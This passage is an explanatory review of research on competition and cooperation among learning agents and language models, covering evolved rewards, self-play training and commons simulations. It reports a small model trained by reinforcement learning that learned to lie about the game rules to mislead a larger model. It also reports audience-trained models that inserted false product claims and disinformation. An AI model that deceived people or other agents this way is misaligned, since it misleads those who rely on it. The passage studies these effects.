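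In one game, agents are young clams that can swim until they choose a place to settle. Settling at once gives a steady supply of food, while rich feeding grounds lie more than ten steps away. A clam that trained alone always settled at once, because it missed out on food with every step it swam and had no sign that anything better existed. Adding an internal reward for curiosity did not reliably help. In a crowd, clams whose shells touched got no food, so they learned to spread out and eventually reached the feeding grounds.

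Leibo and colleagues then tested the clams alone on an island, and the clams still swam out to the distant feeding grounds. This behaviour began as a way to avoid rivals, but the feeding grounds were also the best place for a solitary clam. Fixed groups of 32 clams found them too, though less reliably, so crowding seems to have mattered more than the link between success and population size.

In another game, agents ate two kinds of shrub, each of which grew better with less of the other nearby. Agents earned more reward by sticking to one kind. Populations with four species, each with its own network, earned more than populations with one species, because the species could specialise in different shrubs. Competition for food led to a division of labour that benefited both sides.

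These results provide little evidence about whether selection favours dominance. The agents had no beam or other weapon, so they could compete only by occupying space and eating. The total size of each species was also fixed to limit computation, so a successful species could crowd onto a good island only by leaving other islands, and could never replace its rivals across the whole system.

### How selection can favour generosity

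Selection can also favour concern for others, depending on which successes count towards fitness. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) evolved rewards in a population of 50 agents that played in groups of five. The agents played both Harvest (the orchard game with fines described earlier) and Cleanup, in which apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent does better if others do it.

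Each agent's reward was the sum of its game reward and an internal reward,

$$u_i = \mathbf{v}^{T}\sigma\left(\mathbf{W}^{T}\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}\right)$$

The inputs $\mathbf{f}_i$ summarise how much reward each of the five players has recently received or expects to receive, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights $\mathbf{W}$, $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ form a small "reward network" that evolves. Unlike the values in Capture the Flag, these weights could change sign, because mutation added or subtracted 0.1. An agent could therefore evolve to be rewarded or penalised for other players' success.

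The researchers compared several ways of forming groups and selecting winners:

| Internal reward | Who plays together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random groups | No reward in Cleanup, overharvesting in Harvest |
| Each agent has its own, selected by its own score | Random groups | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| None | Cooperators grouped together | No better than random groups |
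| Each agent has its own, selected by its own score | Cooperators grouped together | High reward in both games |
| The whole group shares one, selected by the group's score | Random groups | High reward in both games |

A made-up example shows why the grouping matters. Suppose each agent normally collects 50 apples, and a generous agent gives up 10 to give each of its four partners 5. Half the population is generous. In random groups, every agent has two generous partners on average, so generous agents end with 50 apples and selfish ones with 60, and selection copies the selfish agents. If generous agents play only with each other, each gives up 10 and receives 20, ending with 60, while selfish agents in their own groups stay at 50, so selection copies the generous agents instead.

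A shared reward network also leads to cooperation, because it spreads according to the group's total score, while each agent's policy still spreads according to its own. A network that makes all five agents generous brings the group 300 apples, compared with 250 for a selfish one. Because the agents share the network, none of them can gain by having a more selfish reward than the others.

The best reward networks differed between the games. Wang and colleagues interpret the network evolved in Cleanup as simply adding to an agent's reward when other players earn rewards. In Harvest, the network combined two strong terms of opposite sign, perhaps because agents also need a reason to stop others from overharvesting. Wang and colleagues assumed that every agent could see exactly what the others earned. Such preferences would be harder to evolve if agents could hide their gains.

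### Selection and the incentive to harm rivals

Copying winning agents can create an incentive that the game does not contain. In Harvest, an agent that maximizes only its own score has no direct reason to give up 1 point to fine another player 50. But if selection compares agents with one another, lowering a rival's score may make the agent that imposed the fine more likely to be copied.

This incentive is stronger in smaller populations. With 50 agents, a fine lowers the average score of the other 49 by about 1.02 points and the shooter loses 1, so the shooter gains almost nothing relative to the others. With five agents, the average of the other four would fall by 12.5, and the shooter would gain 11.5 points relative to them. Small, closed populations should therefore be much more likely to evolve a preference for harming others.

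In Harvest, Wang and colleagues saw more fining when each agent had its own reward network than when the group shared one based on past earnings. That is consistent with selection for harming rivals, but there are other explanations. For example, the fines could have discouraged overharvesting, as they did in the experiments with envious agents.

None of these experiments demonstrated a general drive for dominance. In Capture the Flag, the preferences that grew stronger were useful for winning, while the reward networks in Harvest and Cleanup evolved towards selfishness or cooperation depending on how selection worked. However, none of the experiments tested for such a drive in an unfamiliar setting. A better test would let agents evolve a reward for outscoring others, then move them to a game where outscoring others lowers their own score. If descendants of winners kept giving up points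 to stay ahead, and descendants of randomly chosen agents did not, selection would have produced something close to a desire for rank, as some writers believe it did in our ancestors.

### Use in training language models

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that population-based training had "seen little use" in the later stages of training language models. Researchers more commonly train one model at a time and adjust the settings between runs. The published experiments are fairly small, though developers may use other methods without publishing them.

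Xu and colleagues trained eight copies of a language model in parallel on puzzles, mathematics, programming and office tasks. A copy that fell far behind received the weights of a stronger one and a mixture of both copies' training settings, with some random changes. On a set of logic puzzles, the population averaged 77.6% correct, compared with 75.4% for eight separate runs. With badly chosen starting settings, the population reached 76.4% and the separate runs 40.9%.

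The copies competed for places in the population but never played against each other, and none could gain by making another's answers worse. Selection also acted on settings such as the learning rate and the number of attempts at each task, while the goal of solving the tasks stayed the same. The method therefore copied winners, as the Capture the Flag training did, but lacked that training's evolving internal rewards.

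Self-play with language models often uses a single model rather than a population. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model both writes challenges and answers them, and both roles update the same weights. Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026), in *PopuLoRA*, argue that a model trained this way tends to converge on problems it can already solve. They trained four "teachers" to write programming problems and four "students" to solve them. All eight shared a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters, and each had its own small set of additional weights.

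A teacher earned 1 minus the share of the student's attempts that succeeded, but nothing if all of them failed. If the student succeeded in two of eight attempts, the teacher earned 0.75. The teacher therefore did best with problems that were very hard but still possible. AlphaStar's matching rule paired teachers with students, favouring pairs that were about equally strong. Every ten updates, altered copies or mixtures of the best agents in each group replaced the weakest quarter.

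The teachers' problems became more complex, and the students' success rate rose and fell as each side caught up with the other. On a test of recent competition programming problems, the population averaged 27.0%, compared with 17.3% for a single model that set its own problems. This setup is closer to the competition in StarCraft than Xu and colleagues' method is, because a teacher gains when its student fails. But the rewards for both roles stayed fixed. Training also lasted only 200 updates, so selection could occur at most about 20 times.

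## What reinforcement learning does to language models that compete

The agents in Gathering started with random weights, so they had no cooperative habits to lose when they learned that tagging increased their reward. A language model has already learned from human writing, and developers usually train it further to be helpful. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this earlier training keeps models cooperative once reinforcement learning rewards each player only for its own score. Every model trained this way ended up playing greedily in all three games.

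### Three games of sharing

The first game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated for ten rounds. Two cooperators earn 3 points each per round, and two defectors earn 1 each. A defector facing a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. The prompt did not name the game and called the two choices A and B, to keep a model from repeating what people have written about the game.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. An item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players can see all the values. Each player states how many items of each kind it wants. If the two claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims.

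Trust-and-Split has only one kind of item, ten coins, but adds hidden information and messages. Each of the two players holds a different hand: rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Neither player can see the other's hand, so each sends a message before they claim coins. The game then reveals both hands and both claims, and the next round begins.

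The players earn the most in total if they tell the truth and the one with the winning hand takes all the coins. A greedy player claims all ten coins every time. If each player has the winning hand half the time, the rules give these averages:

| Points per round for one player | The other shares | The other is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| The player shares | 50 | 25 |
| The player is greedy | 52.5 | 27.5 |

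In Trust-and-Split, being greedy gains a player 2.5 points whatever the other player does and lowers the other's score by 25, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The loss is ten times the gain because a greedy player with the losing hand takes five coins that are worth 1 point each to itself and 10 each to the other player.

### How GRPO compares samples

Piche and colleagues trained the models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for teaching language models mathematics and programming. Normally the model writes several answers to one question, and a program scores them. Training then makes the answers that beat the rest of the group more likely and the others less likely. In the version used here, the "advantage" of sample $k$ in a group of $K$ is its reward minus the average reward of the other samples:

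$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m \neq k} R_m$$

The average is a baseline for judging whether a reward is good or bad for that question. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, introduced earlier, uses the average of the whole group instead. With four samples, this only shrinks every advantage by a quarter.

The following example applies the formula to four answers to a mathematics question, one of them correct, and to four separate rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the opponent always cooperates:

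| Sample | Reward for the answer | Advantage | Points in the dilemma | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (correct) | +1 | 5 (defects) | +2 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.33 | 3 (cooperates) | −0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.33 | 3 (cooperates) | −0.67 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.33 | 3 (cooperates) | −0.67 |

The four mathematics answers cannot affect one another, although GRPO grades each against the others as if in a contest. Ordinary training of this kind therefore rewards a model for being above average but gives it no rival to harm.

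The four rounds of the dilemma cannot affect one another either, but each contains an opponent. When the model defects in the first sample, its opponent's score falls from 3 to 0, but the calculation does not include this loss. Training makes defection more likely and cooperation less likely, although each cooperative round earned 3 points. If the opponent always defected, a sample in which the model defected would earn 1 point and the three in which it cooperated would earn 0, so training would still favour defection. Once both players always defect, all samples earn 1 point and all advantages are zero, so training does not push the model back towards cooperation.

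Repeating the game could in principle change this. Against an opponent that cooperates first and then copies the player's last move, always defecting earns 14 points in ten rounds and always cooperating earns 30. But the opponent has to learn to retaliate, and defection probably becomes established before it does.

Games with many turns also need a different kind of group. Each prompt contains everything both players have written so far, so two games soon have no prompts in common, and sampling several continuations at every turn would take too much compute. Piche and colleagues instead compare whole games that start from the same random seed and so have the same hands or item values.

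### The slide into greed

The researchers trained fairly small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. One model played both sides of each game, and each side was rewarded only for its own points.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model began with an average above the greedy payoff of 1 and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models rose above the greedy level for a while and then fell back, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, the trained models claimed as much as they could of every item, including those the other player valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they honestly told each other their hands and then both claimed all the coins. Each player in these pairs earned 27.5 points per round, the same as two greedy players in the table above.

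Even the least valuable coin adds a point to the score, so claiming coins of little value is not necessarily hoarding. When Piche and colleagues rewarded each player for the sum of both scores and left the rest of the method unchanged, pairs in Trust-and-Split earned 49.9 each, almost the maximum of 50. But greedy opponents easily exploited these cooperative players, earning 50.6 while the cooperative players earned 17.5.

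Piche and colleagues describe the untrained models as having cooperative tendencies, but an average above 1 is weak evidence of that, because two players choosing at random in this Prisoner's Dilemma would average 2.25. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. In its tests, the larger models cooperated almost every time when the choices were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect", even with changed payoffs. When the labels became "Circle" and "Square", all four models switched to a noisy mixture of both choices. Reinforcement learning with the neutral labels A and B may therefore have replaced inconsistent play with greedy play, rather than overcoming a strong tendency to cooperate.

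### Learning to mislead a larger model

In self-play, both sides become greedy together. Piche and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that was set to reason only briefly and did not learn during the training. The Qwen model did badly at first in Trust-and-Split. After about 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and its score kept rising while the larger model's fell.

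One of its methods was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, for example, it would say that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and in one published exchange its reasoning contained arithmetic but nothing about whether the other player might be deceiving it. A single run against another OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, had the same result after about 150 steps.

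The agents trained in self-play told the truth about their hands, whereas the small model trained against GPT-OSS-120B lied. Their opponents could explain the difference. A greedy opponent claims all ten coins whatever it hears, so lying to it gains nothing, but GPT-OSS-120B claimed less when it believed it had the losing hand. The small model seems to have learned to lie because this opponent could be fooled. It is still worrying that it learned to deceive a larger model just by trying to score more points, without being rewarded for lying itself.

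### Rewarding reciprocity

To get cooperation without making the players easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. It changes the number that GRPO uses to strengthen or weaken an action. If $A^1_t$ is the agent's own advantage in round $t$ and $A^2_t$ is the other player's, the agent's action now receives

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k$$

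The sum measures how well the agent has been doing, with recent rounds counting most. The method multiplies it by how well the other player does after the current action. Training therefore strengthens actions that help the other player when the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the other player when it has been doing badly. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of this product, and with $\beta = 0$ the method is just GRPO.

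Suppose $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the values used in Split No-Comm. In the second round, the agent gives up some items, so its own advantage is −1 and the other player's is +3. GRPO alone would discourage this. If the agent's advantage in the first round was +2, the extra term is 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 4.86, and the total becomes +3.86, so training encourages generosity. If its first-round advantage was −2, the total is −5.86, and training discourages generosity more strongly than GRPO alone would.

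During training this calculation needs the other player's rewards, but the finished agent sees only what an ordinary player sees. The agents also played about half their training games against stored earlier versions of themselves. On average over eight runs of the Qwen model, they scored as follows:

| Opponent | Split No-Comm: agent / opponent | Trust-and-Split: agent / opponent |
|---|---|---|
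| Another Advantage Alignment agent | 109.8 / 109.8 | 41.6 / 41.6 |
| A player that always cooperates | 134 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| A greedy player | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |

The 109.8 points in the first row are about 86% of the most that two players could earn together in Split No-Comm. Two greedy players earn 82.5 each. The agents lost only a little to greedy opponents. When Piche and colleagues froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it to maximize only the new agent's reward, the new agent learned to cooperate because greed no longer earned it more reward.

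In the second row, the agents took more than their share from players that never retaliated, so they had learned to cooperate with partners that could punish them, not to care about their partners' scores. This is roughly what the formula rewards, since it makes help depend on the agent's own recent success.

The method was also unreliable. In each of the two splitting games, two of the eight runs stayed greedy. The averages in the table include these runs, so the other six must have averaged about 119 and 46 points when playing against themselves. Olmo 3, a model from another family, was trained with the same settings and began producing malformed output after roughly 400 steps in all three runs. Telling an untrained model to repay cooperation with cooperation and greed with greed worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the splitting games.

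Piche and colleagues tested each agent only in the game it had trained on, so their results don't show whether a model that learned to grab coins would also take more than its share of something else. The other evidence on this question comes from studies with different aims.

### What zero-sum self-play carries over

Making language models compete in games lets developers train them without human examples or graders, because the rules determine who won. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used this to teach reasoning. One model played both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker, and a trading game. The reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw.

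In such games one seat often has an advantage, so Liu and colleagues keep a separate running average of the results for each game and seat, and subtract it from each result. If the first player averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win, scored as 1, counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models wrote less and less reasoning until they produced almost nothing but moves.

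Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5% after 400 training steps. The same model reached 39.7% when trained instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through conventional training, gained only 2 points. Liu and colleagues found that some habits of reasoning from the games also appeared in solutions to mathematics problems. Working through cases one by one appeared in 72% of late games and 71% of solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of late games but only 28% of solutions, presumably because fewer mathematics problems call for it.

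These gains do not all come from competition. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new zero-sum games and checked each by having a second model program it independently from the same description. Imitating a larger model's play in these games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5% to 62.5%. Reinforcement learning through self-play then added 2.4 points. When the same larger model instead taught the small one with an equal amount of material that involved no games, the average reached 60.8%, so most of the improvement did not require an opponent.

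Self-play can also stall. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models on games with free conversation, including one in which players try to trick each other into saying a secret word. Eventually, nearly every match ended the same way. The result then equals its running average, so the advantage is zero and the model stops learning, as it does when two players always defect. In a negotiation game, the models' win rate against a fixed opponent fell while their training reward rose. The paper's remedy, giving extra weight to rare outcomes, roughly doubled a small Qwen model's win rate in negotiation, from 17% to 32%.

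In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, one role sets tasks for the other and earns more when the answers score badly. The two roles therefore compete over the group's average score, which serves only as a baseline in ordinary GRPO. In some runs the contest degenerated, and the answering role replied to most requests with Python code because the automatic scorer rated it highly. Adding a quality reward for both roles helped, but the game was then no longer zero-sum.

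The main results in all these works are test scores and win rates, which measure skill. Liu and colleagues come closest to showing a worrying kind of transfer, in a game called Truth and Deception that was not part of training. After training, their model won 84.0% of its games against a fixed opponent, up from 49.6%. But an off-the-shelf model trained to follow instructions won 75.5%, and winning a game about deception does not mean a model will deceive people elsewhere.

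A change in disposition would show up when the model is free to cooperate. Researchers could have a model play a sharing game with neutral labels before and after zero-sum training, and compare it with a model that had the same amount of training without opponents. The model Li and colleagues taught without games would be a suitable comparison. If only the model trained on games became greedier, competition would be the likely cause. If both did, the cause would more likely be something they share, such as better reasoning.

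### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models compete for an audience's approval by writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the winning message and the reasoning that preceded it. A second version of the method also trained the model to predict what the audience would say about both messages.

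This is simpler than GRPO, since it copies winners and discards losers without calculating advantages. El and Zou tested the trained models on new products, candidates and articles, and had GPT-4o look for false or harmful content. The second version of the method gave these results, among others:

| Model and task | Wins against its untrained self | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
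| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. The models made such claims despite instructions to stay truthful. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

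Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose the most, nearly tripling. Other increases were small in absolute terms, and Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular. The paper's abstract makes the link between sales and deception look neater than it was, because it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from a different version of the training method.

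El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by personal biographies. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric rose again, by averages of 18% and 19%. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Misrepresentation and populism therefore seem to be fairly reliable ways to win, while the other effects depend on the audience.

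Competition may not have caused the false claims. The two messages came from the same model, neither could affect the other, and the false claims were aimed at the audience. A model trained to increase a single customer's stated intention to buy, with no competing pitch, might well have learned to make the same false claim about silicone. El and Zou did not include this comparison. Their results are good evidence that training on popularity can make a model less honest, but they do not separate the effect of competition from the effect of training a model to please an audience.

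### Reasoning and free-riding

Reinforcement learning has also produced "reasoning models", which write out long chains of thought before answering. Their training consists largely of problems with checkable answers and need not involve an opponent, yet several of them cooperate less than conventional models.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven share one pool, an agent gets back only about 0.23 of each token it contributes, but if they all contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20. Each round, the agents could also choose to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

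| Model | Average contribution | Share of decisions to give 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% |

People in an earlier version of the experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The reasoning models contributed less than the conventional ones, but only some of them regularly free-rode. At medium effort, o3-mini mostly contributed a fixed amount, around half its tokens. Its average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run.

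In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared pairs of related models in a single round of a similar four-player game. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, and the reasoning model o1 in 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100, and its reasoning version in 2.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of training, because GPT-4o and o1 may differ in their data, size and instruction tuning as well as in how they learned to reason. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found that cooperation across 25 newer models ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso attributes this range to how developers train their models, but comparing finished models cannot show which part of the training matters.

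Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o write out its reasoning in steps before choosing. With 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. Reasoning before a decision can therefore make a model more selfish without any new training, though it does not always do so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 of 100 trials without extended thinking and in 93 with it.

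Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning techniques may carry a zero-sum bias because they originated in programs that beat people at poker. But a prompt alone made GPT-4o less cooperative. A simpler explanation is that keeping the points in a single round earns more no matter what the other players do, and a model that calculates the payoffs is more likely to find that.

The less generous models did not become more aggressive. When models could give up a few points to penalize a player who had taken points from someone else, GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. In repeated games, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players in its own group by benefiting from their contributions, but all-o1 groups averaged 740 points over ten rounds, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. An agent seeking control would have reason to punish or weaken its rivals, but o1 mostly kept its points and left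 the others alone.

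## Why language-model agents overharvest a shared stock

The apple-picking agents learned to strip their orchard over hundreds of episodes. In most commons experiments with language models, researchers instead describe a fishery or a power supply in a prompt and ask an already trained model how much it will take. The game does not train these models, so any overharvesting comes from their earlier training or from how the researchers set up the game.

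### A lake that doubles every month

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one language model fish in the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The game then reveals all the catches, and the agents discuss them in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish never recover. A run lasts at most twelve months.

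From a full lake, the group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. Slightly larger catches ruin it quickly:

| Catch per agent each month | Stock at the start of each month | Lake empties in | Total per agent over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 tons | 100, 100, 100, … | Never | 108 tons |
| 10 tons | 100, 100, 100, … | Never | 120 tons |
| 11 tons | 100, 90, 70, 30 | Month 4 | 39 tons |
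| 12 tons | 100, 80, 40 | Month 3 | 32 tons |
| 20 tons | 100 | Month 1 | 20 tons |

At 12 tons each, the agents take 60 tons in the first month, and the remaining 40 double to 80. In the second month they take another 60, and the remaining 20 double to 40. In the third month they try to take 60 tons, but only 40 are left, so they empty the lake.

Even the sustainable catch of 10 tons per agent leaves no room for mistakes. If one agent takes an extra ton in the first month and everyone then sticks to 10, the shortfall doubles every month. The stock falls to 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36 tons, and the lake is empty in the seventh month. At 9 tons each, the lake could absorb up to 5 extra tons a month. Piatti and colleagues describe GPT-4-turbo as overly cautious because it tended to argue for limits below the sustainable one, but this caution also protects the group against errors.

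Overfishing usually hurts the agent that does it as well as the others. An agent that catches one more ton today leaves two fewer tons next month, four fewer the month after and eight fewer in the third month. If the five agents share these losses equally, its share of the third month's loss is 1.6 tons, more than the extra ton it caught. A selfish agent with some foresight would therefore hold back, unless it expected the others to take whatever it left.

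In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in the fishery and in two other settings with the same mathematics, a shared pasture and a river polluted by factories. Few models limited their use enough to preserve the resource. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, preserving it for all twelve months in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus reached 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo 40%, while most of the smaller models exhausted the resource in the first month.

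Those figures are now mostly outdated. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues repeated the fishery simulation three times per model, and GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 sustained the stock for the full year in every run. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), Borah tested a similar game in which four equal agents shared a pool of money that doubled each round. GPT-5, GPT-4o, o3 and two smaller models kept the pool going for all twelve rounds in every run, and only o4-mini sometimes failed. Borah's game is easier in one respect, because agents also earn something from what they leave in the pool.

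Newer models still fail in a harsher game. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery where each agent had to catch 7 units a round or draw on its savings. An agent that ran out was permanently eliminated. Even when the lake could easily feed all five agents, only 52.5% of groups reached the end without losing one.

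### Misjudging the consequences

Piatti and colleagues blame most of the collapses on poor foresight. They gave each model four sets of 150 questions about the game, ranging from its basic rules to calculations of the safe catch that required guessing what the others would do. Models that scored higher also kept the resource going longer. Scores on the test in which a model chose its catch without discussion tracked survival time most closely, accounting for 92% of its variation. No model chose a sustainable amount on this test more than 30% of the time. However, stronger models tend to do better at everything, so this correlation alone cannot show that arithmetic errors caused the collapses.

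Changing the prompt gives more direct evidence. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the stock would shrink next month. This applies what moral philosophers call "universalization", the question "What if everybody did that?" Groups given the sentence survived four months longer on average. When Curvo and colleagues repeated the experiment, GPT-4o-mini agents without the sentence emptied the lake in the first month, while those with it each caught the maximum total of 120 tons.

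This sentence prompts the agent to imagine everyone acting alike and also gives the safe amount, which the agent would otherwise have to calculate. Testing a version with only the number would show which part matters. Either way, the agents fished less once they had information about the consequences, so many had probably overfished because they misjudged them.

Discussion also reduced overuse. When Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four models that had lasted the year in more than 10% of runs, overuse rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a harvest limit at or below the sustainable level. About half of their remarks were negotiation, and only 1% were excuses or punishments. These groups relied almost entirely on persuasion, whereas the learning agents in the apple orchard had preserved their stock by tagging each other.

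Agreeing to catch 10 tons each is not enough to sustain the stock once an agent has overfished. Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent into groups with four stronger agents. In one published conversation, the GPT-4o-mini agent had caught 20 tons in the first month and agreed to 10 after a DeepSeek agent pointed out the danger. If the other four had caught 10 tons each, the lake then held 80 tons, enough to sustain catches of only 8 tons each. A group that went back to 10 would empty it in the fourth month. This may be roughly what happened to the groups with four GPT-4-turbo agents, which lasted 3.7 months on average. The groups with four DeepSeek agents lasted the whole year, presumably because they cut their catches further while the lake recovered.

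Arithmetic cannot fully explain the overharvesting, though. Curvo and colleagues also wrote a version with the same mathematics as the fishery, in which housemates had to remove trash before it made their house unlivable. Of the 11 models that played both games, three lasted the full year in every run of the fishery, and eight did so in every run of the trash game. Agents sometimes discussed taking turns in the trash game but never in the fishery. Human writing often describes households sharing chores, and a model that follows this pattern could keep the house clean without calculating anything.

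### Failing to coordinate

In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues removed discussion altogether. Their four agents ran households that produced spare electricity by day and needed power at night. An agent that had stored all its own surplus was still 2.75 kilowatt-hours short each night, so the four together wanted 11 from a shared reserve. The reserve could hold 60, started at 30, and renewed itself each day by

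$$rS\left(1-\frac{S}{K}\right)$$

where $S$ is the amount stored, $K$ is the capacity, and $r$ sets the speed of renewal. Renewal is fastest when the reserve is half full. The researchers varied $r$ so that this peak was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kilowatt-hours a day.

Each group had four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. In the prompt, every agent was instructed to keep its own electricity supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce what was available to everyone later. All three models preserved the reserve when the peak was at least 11 but ran it down when the peak was lower. At a peak of 9.17, the reserve was almost empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs.

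A shrinking reserve also renews more slowly. With $r = 0.611$, which gives the peak renewal of 9.17 a day, a reserve that has fallen from 30 to 15 gains only 6.9 a day. Households that still draw 11 a night then drain it much faster than at the start. Most of the resulting shortages came in the second half of the 24 rounds, so the agents that had overused the reserve also suffered them.

The agents could have avoided draining the reserve by switching off some appliances or giving it more of their daytime surplus. The researchers calculated a policy for all four households that did so and kept the reserve healthy. They also calculated what households would do if each cared only about its own supply. These selfish households also preserved the reserve with a discount factor of 0.95 per round, but with 0.90 they drained it much as the language models had. Self-interest alone therefore does not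 explain the depletion. The agents behaved more like impatient planners, although the comparison is imperfect because the calculations assumed an endless game.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this a coordination failure, but they acknowledge that poor planning or partly misunderstanding how the reserve renews itself would look the same. When they set Gemini to reason for longer, the reserve's average shortfall from the half-full level dropped from 46% to 10%, which suggests that planning matters for at least one model. GPT and Grok did not improve. Agents could not hoard from the reserve, because none could request more than it still needed that night.

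Poor coordination can also leave a resource unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had 16 agents each send one job to one of two servers. Server A had failed and then recovered, but an outdated status report still listed it as down. In one test, Claude Haiku 5.5 agents never tried A unless the prompt explained that it might recover.

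More surprisingly, the agents wasted capacity in a second test after they had all seen a record of a successful request to server A. Nine jobs remained, with time for one more round. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so the group could complete eight. Four of the five models sent nearly every job to A, completing about six and leaving B idle. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to B and completed 4.9 on average.

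These agents took too much from one another unintentionally. If eight agents go to A, the ninth has a two-thirds chance of success there and would be certain to succeed at B, so choosing B is in its own interest. But nine copies of the same model that read identical prompts choose A with the same probability, so a choice that looks sensible for one agent can overcrowd A when nearly all of them make it. The best probability they could share is about 74%, which would complete 7.4 jobs on average.

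Ezaki and colleagues therefore gave each agent a random number, with no instructions for using it. When the agents had different numbers, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 7.25 jobs instead of 6, and Gemini completed 7.25 instead of 5. Giving the whole group the same number did not have this effect, and Haiku kept choosing A whatever number it received. Identical copies could also cause trouble in a fishery, because if one agent makes a mistake, the other four are likely to make it too.

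### Agents told to be selfish

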